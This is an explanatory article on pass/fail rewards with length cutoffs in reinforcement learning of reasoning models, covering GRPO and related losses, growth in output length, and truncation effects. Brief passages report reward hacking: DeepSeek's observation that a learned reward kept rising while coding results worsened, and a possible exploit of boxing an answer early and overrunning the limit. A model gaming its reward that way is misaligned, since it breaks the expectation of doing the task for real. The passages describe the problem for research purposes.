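# Pass/fail rewards with a length cutoff: how they shape the length, repetition and quality of reasoning models' output

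## What is a pass/fail reward with a length cutoff?

A pass/fail reward with a length cutoff is a scoring rule for training language models to reason. The model answers a question that has a known solution, and a program gives the output 1 point if the answer is correct and in the required form, and the whole output is within a fixed length. Every other output gets 0. The rule suits mathematics, programming and logic puzzles because a program can check the answer without anyone reading the working.

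### Reasoning models and checkable answers

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a short chunk of text, such as a word or part of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software running the model draws one. Writing stops when the model produces an end marker or the software halts it. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working, called the chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. This working can be very long. *THINKPRUNE* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one small reasoning model wrote an average of 15,484 tokens per problem on the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition whose answers are single numbers.

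Developers get models to reason like this largely through reinforcement learning. The model normally makes several complete attempts, called rollouts, at each question; 16 is common. A program called the verifier scores each rollout by extracting its final answer and comparing it with the stored answer. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model has no worked solutions to copy during this stage. The verifier doesn't grade the chain of thought, so a lucky guess after muddled working gets the same score as a careful derivation.

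Verifiers are simple programs, so developers adapt the training questions to them. In its report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes having its model put final mathematical answers in a box, using a typesetting command, so that the verifier could find them reliably. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code against test cases. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. For *DAPO* (2025), a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University selected or rewrote questions so that every answer was an integer. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c.

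Every training run also needs a maximum length, even if its developers don't mind long answers. A model that has started repeating itself may never produce its end marker, so without a cap a rollout could run on indefinitely. Rollouts that do end can still take a lot of compute. DeepSeek sampled 8,192 outputs at a time for R1-Zero, the model it trained by reinforcement learning alone. If every output in such a batch reached the eventual limit of 65,536 tokens, the batch would contain more than 500 million tokens. *DAPO* also points out that the longest rollouts typically dominate generation time when the whole system waits for a batch to finish.

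These limits have grown quickly. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper on mathematical reasoning, used a limit of 1,024 tokens. R1-Zero's limit was 32,768 tokens until training step 8,200 and 65,536 afterwards.

### The reward

Write L for the cutoff, the maximum number of tokens a rollout may contain in training. The reward R for one rollout is then:

R = 1 if the verifier can extract an answer, the answer is correct, and the output has at most L tokens

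R = 0 otherwise

Suppose the model is asked "What is 17 × 24?" and told to put its final answer in a box. L is 4,000, and the model produces four rollouts.

- One multiplies 17 by 20 and by 4, adds 340 and 68, writes 408 in a box and stops after 150 tokens. It scores 1.
- One makes a slip in the addition, boxes 398 and stops. It scores 0.
- One reaches 408 and stops, but writes "so the answer is 408" in plain text. The verifier finds no box, so the score is 0.
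- One reaches 408 early, doubts it, tries three other methods and is still checking when it hits token 4,000. It has not boxed anything, and it scores 0.

The format gate is the rule that an answer counts only in the prescribed form. A rollout that runs out of room, as one did here, is a truncated rollout, and a pass/fail reward that gives such rollouts 0 is a truncation reward. All three failed rollouts score 0, although only one got the sum wrong. Of the other two, one left out the box and one didn't finish. Length doesn't affect the score below the cutoff, so the successful rollout would still have scored 1 if it had taken 3,900 tokens instead of 150.

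### Two ways of applying the limit

Published versions of the rule differ slightly in what they check. Hou and colleagues cut the output Y after L tokens, written clip(Y, L), and set R = 1 if the verifier can extract a correct answer from what remains. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, check the whole output o and set R = 1 if it is correct and |o| ≤ τ, where |o| is its length in tokens and τ, which corresponds to L, is 3,500.

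Both rules give the same score when the answer comes at the end of the output, as Hou and colleagues assume it does. They reason that clipping any output longer than L removes its answer, so the output gets a reward of 0. But suppose a rollout boxes 408 at token 900 and then keeps checking past token 4,000. A verifier that searches the clipped text may find the box and give a reward of 1, while the whole-output rule gives 0. This should be rare if the verifier reads only the text after the chain of thought. If it accepts a box anywhere, a model can box the correct answer early, continue past the limit and still get the reward under clipping.

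Under the whole-output rule, Zhao and colleagues also stop generation at 3,500 tokens, so no rollout can exceed the limit and checking the token count alone would never fail one. Presumably, the model must produce its end marker within the limit to pass.

Hou and colleagues enforce the length limit through the reward and also state it in the training prompt, which asks the model to keep its output within a given number of tokens.

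### From reward to update

A score of 1 or 0 does not yet determine how the model should change. Most work on this kind of training uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. Older methods trained a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and compares each rollout with the others for the same question. If a group of G rollouts has rewards R₁ to R_G, rollout i gets the advantage

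Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

that is, its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the tokens of that rollout more probable and a negative one makes them less probable. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the model, and many versions add a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy.

The four rollouts above have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The successful rollout therefore gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so in the truncated rollout the update lowers the probability of the early lines that correctly worked out 408 as well as the needless checking that followed.

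Some developers give a failed answer a reward of −1 instead of 0, as *DAPO* does. This doesn't change the advantages under plain GRPO, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. Rewards of +1, −1, −1 and −1 still give advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. The scale matters once developers add another term to the reward, such as a penalty that grows with length, because right and wrong answers differ by two points instead of one.

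When all the rewards in a group are equal, each one equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) proved that, for pass/fail rewards, the update equals the standard deviation of the rewards multiplied by the difference between the average direction favouring the successes and the average direction favouring the failures. If k of the G rollouts succeed, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, which is largest when half the rollouts succeed and zero when all or none do.

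Such silent groups are common. If the model solves a question with probability p on each try, the G rollouts are all right or all wrong with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. A group of eight is silent less than 1% of the time for a question the model solves half the time, but about 66% of the time for one it solves 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the measured solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset and estimated that 44% of groups of eight are silent. Many developers filter these groups out. *DAPO* keeps sampling until its batch contains only questions with at least one right and one wrong rollout, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), a later training recipe, applies the same condition.

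A truncated rollout and a wrong one both score 0, so a group made up entirely of wrong and truncated rollouts gives no training signal, just like a group of eight wrong answers. If nearly everything a model writes overruns L, the truncation reward provides almost no signal.

Algorithms other than GRPO can also use the reward. Zhao and colleagues removed GRPO's mean, standard deviation and penalty for drifting from the reference copy, which leaves ordinary training on the model's own successful outputs. Rollouts that score 0 then have no effect on the update, whereas GRPO makes their tokens less likely if another rollout in the group succeeded.

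### Where the design came from

GRPO originally used scores from a learned reward model, a neural network trained to judge the quality of an answer, instead of pass/fail rewards. *DeepSeekMath* scored 64 rollouts for each question this way. By the time of R1-Zero, DeepSeek had replaced the reward model with fixed rules for all reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* says that learned reward models are open to reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds outputs that score well without being good, and that retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the training process.

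The report's evidence for reward hacking is indirect, because it comes from a reward model for helpfulness rather than one that graded mathematics. As training went on, the reward kept rising while the model's results on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, got worse. This gives a concrete example of the worry, but it doesn't show how a learned grader of mathematical answers would have fared. In the version published in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) claim that a reward assigned by a model is more open to exploitation than one assigned by predefined rules. They also concede that nobody has a dependable rule for tasks such as writing.

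R1-Zero's actual reward was a sum of two parts with equal weight:

Reward = accuracy reward + format reward

The accuracy reward for a mathematics question was 1 if the answer matched the reference and 0 if it did not. The format reward went to outputs that put the chain of thought between a pair of tags, which kept it separate from the answer and made it easier to study. Because the two rewards were added together, the total was not strictly pass/fail. If the format reward is also worth 1, a wrong answer with the tags scores 1 and a correct answer with the tags scores 2. Under a format gate, the wrong answer would score 0. For R1, the model that followed R1-Zero, DeepSeek added a term for the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language.

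Later recipes are mostly simpler. Hou and colleagues describe their reward as DeepSeek's with clipping added, but their formula gives no separate points for format, and an answer that the verifier cannot extract fails. *Reasoning Curriculum* rewards only correctness, on the grounds that format rewards can hinder the model from exploring different ways to solve a problem.

The purpose of the length limit also changed. DeepSeek set a high limit for R1-Zero and then doubled it, at which point both the length of the model's outputs and its performance jumped. Hou and colleagues used low limits to shorten the output. They took models that already wrote at length and trained them further under limits of 4,000, 3,000 or 2,000 tokens. One of those models had been averaging 10,355 tokens across four mathematics benchmarks, and they report halving the length of its AIME answers with a 2% drop in accuracy.

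## Why do models rewarded only for correct answers write more and more?

A pass/fail reward gives no points for length, yet models trained on it often write longer outputs as training goes on. One explanation is that extra reasoning raises accuracy, so rewarding correct answers favours it. Another is that the training update treats long and short outputs differently, even when their scores are equal. There is good evidence for both, and both effects can occur in the same training run.

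### Extra working can raise accuracy

The best-known case is R1-Zero, whose average output grew steadily during training while its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model increasingly checked its results, went back over earlier steps and tried other methods. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in these passages.

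Checking an answer takes extra tokens but can make a model right more often. Suppose a model solves a question 60% of the time in a single attempt. If it then checks its result, catches half of its errors, never rejects a right answer and makes one fresh attempt after each error it catches, it is right 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 72% of the time. Rollouts that include a check score 1 more often than rollouts that don't, so GRPO makes the tokens that begin a check more probable, and outputs get longer even though the reward doesn't depend on length.

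In an example the philosopher Toby Ord uses, reinforcement learning improved a model somewhat at a fixed number of tokens and also enabled it to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer. He attributes most of the gain to the longer chains.

Accuracy improves less with each extra token as outputs grow. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained a trillion-parameter model to work at three levels of effort. At the lowest level, it averaged 2,353 tokens and scored 64.0% on the 2025 AIME. The middle level averaged 8,085 tokens and scored 88.1%, and the highest averaged 20,817 tokens and scored 91.0%. The first 5,700 or so extra tokens came with a gain of about 24 percentage points, and the next 12,700 or so with a gain of about 3.

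Longer outputs are not always more accurate, and training does not always lengthen them. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) rewarded a small vision-language model directly for length. Its outputs became much longer, but accuracy stayed roughly level. *Rank-R1* (2025), which trained models to rank search results, found no noticeable growth in length. It suggests this is because the models had already learned to follow instructions and because the task needs less reasoning than mathematics does.

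It is also hard to tell how much of R1-Zero's improvement came from the added checking. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the base model DeepSeek used for R1-Zero already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "aha" before any reinforcement learning. They also found that R1-Zero's answers with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate. This is only weak evidence that checking doesn't help, because harder questions probably prompt more reflection.

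### How GRPO's loss treats long answers

Liu, Chen and colleagues' main finding concerns the loss, the quantity that the training software minimises. GRPO first averages the loss over the tokens in each rollout and then averages over the rollouts in the group. Leaving aside the limits on the size of an update, each token in rollout i gets the weight

Aᵢ / (G × |oᵢ|)

where Aᵢ is the advantage, G the group size and |oᵢ| the length in tokens.

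In a group of four answers with one right, each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.58. If a wrong answer has 1,000 tokens, each token gets a weight of −0.58/(4 × 1,000), or −0.000145. If it has 10,000 tokens, each gets −0.0000145. Each token in the longer answer therefore gets a tenth of the penalty, even though both answers are equally wrong.

The model chooses its output one token at a time, so these weights affect its later choices. Tokens that lead to short wrong answers become less probable faster than tokens that lead to long ones, so over many updates the remaining wrong answers tend to be long. Among correct answers, GRPO's division by length favours short ones: each token in a correct answer of 1,000 tokens is reinforced ten times as strongly as each token in one of 10,000.

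Liu, Chen and colleagues removed GRPO's division by length and its division by the standard deviation of the rewards to make Dr. GRPO. They derived it from the standard formula for maximising expected reward, which contains neither division. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics using each method. Outputs grew as the reward rose with both methods, and with GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO reduced this later growth and made wrong answers on the test benchmarks substantially shorter.

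The bias seems to explain part of the growth in length, especially growth that adds little accuracy, but not the early rise. Dividing by length may not account for the whole difference, because the comparison changed two terms at once.

The same flaw appears in implementations of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies. PPO's formula doesn't divide by the length of the output, but Liu, Chen and colleagues inspected five popular open-source implementations and found that all five did. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless. This weakens the argument that, because outputs grow under both PPO and GRPO, something other than the loss must cause the growth.

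### DAPO's remedy and a conflicting result

ByteDance and Tsinghua's *DAPO* also drops the averaging within each rollout. It adds up the loss over every token in the group and divides by the group's total number of tokens, so each token gets the weight

Aᵢ / (|o₁| + … + |o_G|)

All tokens in wrong answers to the same question now get the same penalty, regardless of the answer's length, so a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens has ten times the total influence on the update of one with 1,000.

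*DAPO* gives two reasons for the change. Averaging within each rollout weakens what the model learns from good long solutions, and it penalises too lightly the gibberish and repetition that very long outputs often contain. With the original averaging, length and randomness both rose, which the team considered unhealthy. The new loss raised the AIME score only from 41 to 42, but the team found that it made training more stable and the growth in length healthier.

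Tang and colleagues got a seemingly opposite result. When they compared the two methods on a 104-billion-parameter model, weighting every token equally made the chain of thought grow considerably, while averaging within each rollout kept its length flat. They use equal weighting in the first stage of training to get a base model to reason at length, then switch to averaging.

The two results may be compatible, even though equal weighting restrained length in one training run and increased it in the other. Equal weighting gives long rollouts more total influence, whether they are right or wrong. This should push length down if the longest outputs are mostly gibberish that fails, but push it up if long rollouts succeed more often than short ones, as they may when a base model is only starting to reason. This explanation is a conjecture.

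### An algorithm that shortens outputs

Changing the algorithm can reverse the trend toward longer outputs. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) is a relative of GRPO that developers use partly because it is more stable for some large models. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model with each algorithm, keeping the other settings the same. The model's outputs got longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO.

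They trace the difference to clipping, which stops the model from changing too much in one update. GRPO compares the new and old probabilities of each token and ignores tokens whose probability has already changed too much. GSPO makes one comparison for the whole rollout, so it ignores a rollout entirely or not at all. Developers commonly set the limits to leave more room for raising probabilities than for lowering them, so GSPO discards more wrong rollouts than correct ones. The correct rollouts then dominate the update. GSPO weights tokens by rollout length much as GRPO does, so it reinforces tokens in short correct rollouts the most, and outputs shrink.

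GSPO therefore has the same bias as GRPO, but a different balance of right and wrong answers determines its direction. Liu, Yin and colleagues think the bias matters less in GRPO because the contributions of right and wrong rollouts roughly cancel. Liu, Chen and colleagues consider GRPO's bias more serious.

One fix multiplies each rollout's loss by its length. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the average output from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens and the 2024 AIME score from 11.8% to 14.7%. In a 30-billion-parameter model, it raised the average output from 6,757 to 11,014 tokens and the score from 76.7% to 83.6%. The original algorithm had been limiting useful reasoning in these runs, which supports the view that extra tokens can improve accuracy.

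Output length also depended on the training questions. Training with GSPO on one set of image-based questions shortened the vision-language model's outputs, but they grew when the training set also included *DAPO*'s mathematics problems, which need more complex reasoning.

### Length as a by-product of the loss

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that responses grow longer mainly because training minimises the loss, and that this growth is distinct from the accuracy gains that accompany it.

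Their main theorem concerns PPO. PPO passes the final score back through the output, and its influence shrinks by a factor λ with each token. At the usual setting of λ = 0.95, a token 100 places before the end gets about 0.6% of the weight of the last token. For a long output these weights add up to about 1/(1 − λ) = 20, however many tokens it has. If the software then averages the loss over all T tokens, the average is roughly proportional to

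−R / (T × (1 − λ))

where R is the final score minus the score that PPO's second network was predicting just before the end. For a wrong answer with R = −0.5, this comes to 0.01 at 1,000 tokens and 0.001 at 10,000. A longer wrong answer has a lower loss. For a right answer the sign flips, and a shorter one has the lower loss.

The result assumes that the only reward comes at the end, wrong answers score below zero, λ is less than 1, and the software averages over the output's length. If λ = 1, the main term no longer depends on length. The result also assumes that the second network's predictions change very little from one token to the next. This condition is harder to meet for very long outputs because the theorem's error term does not shrink as the output grows.

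A lower loss also does not by itself make the output longer. Training adjusts the probabilities of tokens and cannot adjust T directly, so any effect on length has to come through the weights on individual tokens, much as it does in the GRPO example.

Fatemi and colleagues tested the idea on four olympiad problems that a small reasoning model never solved despite many attempts, so every rollout scored −0.5. They trained the model on these problems using PPO with a 20,000-token limit, and the loss fell consistently as outputs got longer. Better accuracy cannot explain the longer outputs, because no rollout was ever right. The experiment is good evidence that PPO can lengthen outputs without any benefit, but it uses an extreme case and doesn't measure how much of the growth in ordinary training has the same cause.

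GRPO behaved differently on unsolvable problems. Every rollout was wrong, so the reward gave no training signal and didn't push outputs to be longer. Only the penalty for drifting from the reference model still affected training, and the shortest outputs became shorter. Under GRPO, wrong answers can therefore increase length only when another rollout in the group succeeds.

Fatemi and colleagues base their explanation for those mixed groups on the end marker rather than on dividing by length. The penalty for a wrong answer also falls on the marker that ended it, so the model becomes less likely to stop there. When the answer is right, GRPO makes stopping there more likely. They object that Liu, Chen and colleagues consider only the division by length, though a longer output also has more terms in the sum being divided. Both accounts predict an effect in the same direction, and both mechanisms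 could operate together.

If this is correct, more training on problems that the model can sometimes solve should shorten its outputs. Fatemi and colleagues report that a second phase of such training, using a very small set of problems, made outputs substantially shorter while maintaining or improving accuracy.

### Growth on questions the model already solves

Extra reasoning helps least on questions that a model already answers correctly. Tang and colleagues tracked simple questions that their model got right on its first rollout, and found that its answers to them still grew longer as training went on. They call this length inertia.

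The researchers attribute the growth in length to the equal weighting of tokens, which gives longer outputs more credit. GRPO-style advantages may also contribute. When every rollout for an easy question is right, the group gives no training signal, so the update does nothing to keep those answers short. Habits the model learns on harder questions can then spread to the easy ones. Some of the measured growth may also come from the choice of questions. If the researchers selected a new set of solved questions from each batch, the sample would have included harder ones as the model improved.

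Tang and colleagues also compared training runs with limits of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. The larger limit nearly doubled the average length for a marginal improvement in reward. They conclude that the model fills whatever space it has, regardless of how hard the problem is. (A loose format rule caused separate growth in another run, where the model added text after its answer.)

Other training runs don't support such a strong conclusion. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), *DAPO*'s outputs settled at around 5,000 tokens under a limit of 16,000, and those of another model, Light-R1, at about 9,000 under a limit of 24,000, so both used only about a third of the limit. A higher limit can lead to much longer outputs, as it did for R1-Zero, but the size of the increase and its benefit depend on the model, the questions and the loss.

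Later work on the trillion-parameter model suggests that much of its added text was unnecessary. Tang and colleagues took the shortest correct rollout for each question, used the model to cut the parts it classified as redundant, and retrained the original base model on the result. The retrained model wrote much shorter outputs, and its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 89.1% to 92.3%.

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI agrees with Ord that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer outputs, but finds that the number of tokens needed to reach a fixed score can fall quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. The drop has more than one cause, because these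 are different models and o4-mini was on a high effort setting while GPT-5.2 was on a low one.

### Why wrong answers are often longer

Within a single model, longer outputs are wrong more often. Fatemi and colleagues measured this for a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model's correct answers averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong ones 11,519. On the harder 2024 AIME, the averages were 7,462 and 14,269. Phi-4, which is not a reasoning model, showed the same pattern on MATH500, averaging 529 tokens for correct answers and 1,107 for wrong ones.

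Hard questions lead to both long outputs and failures, so long outputs can fail more often even if writing more doesn't make a model less accurate. The reasoning model's right answers on AIME were more than twice as long as its right answers on MATH500, which fits this explanation.

Suppose a model attempts 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. It writes 2,000 tokens on every easy question and solves 90% of them, and it writes 10,000 tokens on every hard question and solves 20% of them. Its right answers then average about 3,450 tokens and its wrong answers about 9,100. Length has no effect on accuracy in this example, because every answer to a given type of question has the same length. Cutting the hard answers to 2,000 tokens could easily make the model worse.

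Even on a single question, an output may be long because the model has gone wrong and keeps trying, whereas it can stop early if it finds a convincing answer. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question controls for the question's difficulty, but not for this effect. A better test is to vary how much working the model may do and measure how its accuracy changes.

Length itself can still cause failures. Fatemi and colleagues describe dead ends, points in the output from which the model is unlikely to recover, such as endless repetition or a complete detour from the problem. As the model writes more, it has more chances to find the answer but also more chances to reach a dead end. When a dead end is the more likely of the two, a longer attempt is more likely to fail.

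## How can a limit that ignores length below it make a model write less?

A truncation reward gives the same score to a correct answer of 100 tokens as to one that finishes just inside the limit. It can still shorten a model's outputs, because long attempts are more likely to be cut off and get no reward. Training makes successful attempts more probable, and with a cutoff these are usually shorter, on average, than the attempts that would have succeeded without one.

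### Two ways to earn more reward

To score 1, a rollout has to finish within L tokens and be correct. For any one question, the expected reward is therefore

expected reward = P(finishes within L) × P(correct, given that it finishes) = f × a

where f is the finishing rate and a is the accuracy of finished outputs. A model that finishes 60% of its rollouts and gets 70% of those right earns 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 on average. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), on the training of a family of open reasoning models, derives this formula. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, reach the same split using survival analysis, with right and wrong answers as two competing ways for an output to end.

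If both factors change a little, the reward changes by about

a × (change in f) + f × (change in a)

In the example, raising the share of rollouts that finish by one percentage point adds 0.7 points to the reward, and raising accuracy by one point adds 0.6. If the model finished only 10% of its rollouts, the same increase in finishing would still add 0.7 points, but the same increase in accuracy would add just 0.1. So when most rollouts overrun, finishing more often raises the reward faster than improving accuracy does. Once nearly all of them finish, the model can only gain by improving accuracy. Zhao and colleagues point out that the truncation reward needs no coefficient to weigh brevity against correctness, because it combines them into one test.

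A higher finishing rate requires the model to reach its end marker sooner, including on attempts that are going badly, while higher accuracy requires better reasoning in the space available. Training favours both, but it only has to raise their product, the share of all rollouts that succeed, so one can fall while the other rises. Suppose 40 of 100 rollouts overrun and 42 of the other 60 are right. If 20 of the overrunning rollouts start to finish and 10 of those are right, successes rise from 42 to 52, but the accuracy of finished outputs drops from 70% to 65%.

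The Skywork team saw this pattern in a run with a limit of 8,000 tokens, where about 40% of rollouts were truncated at first. The overall success rate rose from the start, mainly because the model finished more often. The accuracy of finished outputs fell sharply over the first 100 steps and then rose slightly. The fall may reflect a change in which outputs finished rather than worse reasoning. Jiang and colleagues note that accuracy among finished outputs is measured on a different set of outputs at each token budget. Training also changes the set, and the newly finished outputs probably came from harder questions.

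Test scores under a limit also mix the two factors. In *Shorter but not Worse*, Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model with a limit of 16,000 tokens. Its score on the 2025 AIME under the same limit rose from about 33% to about 70%. Over the same period, the share of training responses cut off by the limit fell sharply from above 15%. The researchers describe the final model as matching the original's accuracy with shorter solutions, so much of the rise probably came from the model finishing more often.

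### A group of eight

Suppose L is 4,000 and the model makes eight attempts at one question. Two are correct, at 1,500 and 3,500 tokens. Two are short and wrong. Two more are on course for the correct answer but would need 5,000 and 9,000 tokens to get there, and the last two are looping. With the cutoff, a quarter of the rollouts score 1, as in the 17 × 24 example, so the advantages are the same as there. Without it, four would score 1, and the mean and standard deviation would both be 0.5. (Some much higher limit would have to stop the loops.)

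| Rollout | Advantage with L = 4,000 | Advantage with no cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at 1,500 tokens | +1.73 | +1 |
| Correct at 3,500 tokens | +1.73 | +1 |
| Short and wrong (two rollouts) | −0.58 each | −1 each |
| Would be correct at 5,000 tokens | −0.58 | +1 |
| Would be correct at 9,000 tokens | −0.58 | +1 |
| Looping (two rollouts) | −0.58 each | −1 each |

The two successes get the same advantage, although one is more than twice as long as the other. GRPO's original loss does give each token of the shorter one about 2.3 times as much weight as each token of the longer one, but it does so by averaging over each response's length, which would happen without a cutoff.

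The cutoff pushes the model towards brevity by turning the two slow attempts into failures. It reduces the outputs that the update reinforces from four, averaging 4,750 tokens, to two, averaging 2,500. The slow attempts now get the same penalty as the loops, even though their reasoning was sound and one needed only another 1,000 tokens. The penalty for the short wrong answers also shrinks, from −1 to −0.58, because failure has become more common in the group.

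A tighter limit makes success rarer and reinforces each success more strongly. At L = 2,000, only the shortest correct answer would succeed, with an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven would get −0.38 each. At L = 1,000, no answer would succeed, so all eight advantages would be zero.

The clearest length signal comes from questions the model would always get right without a cutoff. If all eight attempts would reach the correct answer but two overrun the cutoff, the six that finish get +0.58 and the two that don't get −1.73. Only length separates the successes from the failures, so without the cutoff all eight would get the same reward and the group would contribute nothing to the update.

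### When the cutoff gives no length signal

If no rollout reaches L, the cutoff changes no rewards, so it doesn't affect training. Outputs can still grow or shrink for the reasons that apply to any pass/fail reward. If they grow, as they did on the easy questions that Tang and colleagues tracked, some eventually reach L and the cutoff starts to affect training.

A limit may therefore have no effect on a model that already stops well short of it. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) reports that many models with very large context windows (the amount of text a model can handle at once) almost never reason for more than 16,000 tokens. The paper suggests that their developers trained them to produce outputs of up to that length. A 32,000-token cutoff would hardly ever affect such a model.

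The effect of a limit can be small. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) reports results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose outputs averaged about 6,000 tokens on four mathematics benchmarks. Further training with a limit of 8,192 tokens shortened its outputs by only 5.6%. A limit of 4,096 shortened them by only 7.6%, even though many more rollouts should have exceeded it, so the share of rollouts that exceed the limit can't fully explain how much outputs shorten.

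The signal also disappears if every rollout in a group reaches L, because they all score 0. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with a limit of 4,000 tokens and 16 rollouts per question. At the start of training, nearly half the questions had no successful rollout, mainly because all 16 reached the limit.

An even tighter limit can remove almost all of the training signal. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) capped a 4-billion-parameter model at 2,048 tokens without training it for the shorter length, and 93.3% of its outputs hit the cap. If every question had that truncation rate, all eight rollouts in a group would overrun about 57% of the time. This happens more often when the rate varies between questions, and on the two hardest sets of competition problems almost every output hit the cap.

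The capped model still scored 31.9%, although only 6.7% of its outputs finished, so the grader presumably found correct answers in some of the text that the cap had cut short. Under the rule that checks clipped text, such answers could still earn a reward and preserve some training signal.

When questions vary in difficulty, one limit can be too loose for some and too tight for others. In *The Halt Vector*, Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) took 3,000 problems with eight recorded attempts at each and worked out which groups of attempts would give a training signal under various rewards. Correct answers averaged about 2,300 tokens on easy problems and 7,400 on hard ones. A single limit left about 52% of the problems with no signal, which they consider a drawback. But the model had solved 57% of the problems on all eight attempts and 17% on none, so a reward for correctness alone would have left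 about 74% without a signal. The limit appears to have added more signal than it removed, probably because in some groups where every answer was correct, some answers met the limit and others exceeded it.

If the model learns to finish sooner on easier questions and the habit carries over to harder ones, one attempt in a previously silent group may eventually fit within L, and that question then starts to contribute to training. This is a deduction, but it is consistent with Hou and colleagues' finding that AIME answers became roughly half as long. After training with a limit of 4,000 tokens, those answers still averaged 8,301 tokens when the model had room for 32,768. That is about twice the training limit, so many attempts at such questions would have scored 0 in training, yet the answers became shorter.

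### Why outputs can end up far below the limit

A model's outputs vary widely in length even on the same question. Jiang and colleagues show three attempts by one model to find the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. One gave the right answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another made a division error, rejected 97 and gave 353 after 3,032 tokens. The third was still testing small primes one at a time when it reached the 4,096-token cap.

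Because of this variation, a model can finish reliably only if its average length is well below L. Suppose the lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half the mean. For 95% of rollouts to finish within 4,000 tokens, the mean has to be about 2,200, and for 99%, about 1,850. Going from 95% to 99% requires cutting the average by another 350 tokens but raises the success rate by at most four points, so the pressure to shorten weakens as more rollouts finish.

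The reward also makes a safety margin worthwhile. A correct answer gets full reward if it ends 500 tokens before the limit, but none if it runs one token over. Aiming just below the limit is risky because a model has no built-in count of the tokens it has written and often can't predict how long the rest of a calculation will take. Both this argument and the bell-curve calculation are deductions, and neither measures how much a margin actually shortens answers.

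The mix of questions can reduce the average length further. Bounhar and colleagues kept moderately easy problems that many training recipes discard, and their model's solutions became nearly half as long with no separate length penalty. They argue that short, solvable problems supply most of the reward, while very hard ones contribute little because attempts at them overrun or fail. Liu, Dong and colleagues also cite easy questions to explain why the output length in one run settled at about 2,000 tokens under a limit of 4,000. Groups in which every rollout succeeds provide no training signal, so any direct pressure toward shorter solutions must come from questions that the model solves on most attempts but not all.

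Average output length can fall even when typical outputs don't get shorter. Jayabahu and Adeleke trained a model with a simple length penalty and found that its mean reasoning length fell by about 6%, while the median rose from 4,100 tokens to 4,414. The reduction came mostly from rollouts in which the model had reached a confident answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one. They conclude that a single score for a 5,000-token text gives the model too little information about where to stop, so training only trims the longest outputs. This evidence is indirect, because they tested length penalties and separate budgets for each problem, not a fixed cutoff. Still, a cutoff acts only on the longest outputs by design, and average lengths alone can't show whether the rest have changed.

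### What the reward encourages

There is good evidence that models learn to finish within the limit. In *PAEC*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a limit of 3,072 tokens with a small mathematics model. About a tenth of its outputs overran at first, but the share soon fell and stayed low. It also fell in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* and in Bounhar and colleagues' training. The penalty for overrunning seems to matter more than the limit itself. When truncated outputs did not count in the update, outputs shortened less in the Skywork run and grew faster in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), which trained coding models.

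A cutoff should also discourage checks that use too many tokens. In the earlier example, a check raised accuracy from 60% to 72%. If that model finishes 95% of its rollouts without the check, its expected reward is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. The check raises the expected reward only if the model still finishes more than about 79% of its rollouts, because 0.79 × 0.72 is also about 0.57. The check may fit easily within the limit on an easy question but cause many more overruns on a hard one, so the pressure to skip it is strongest on questions where mistakes are more likely.

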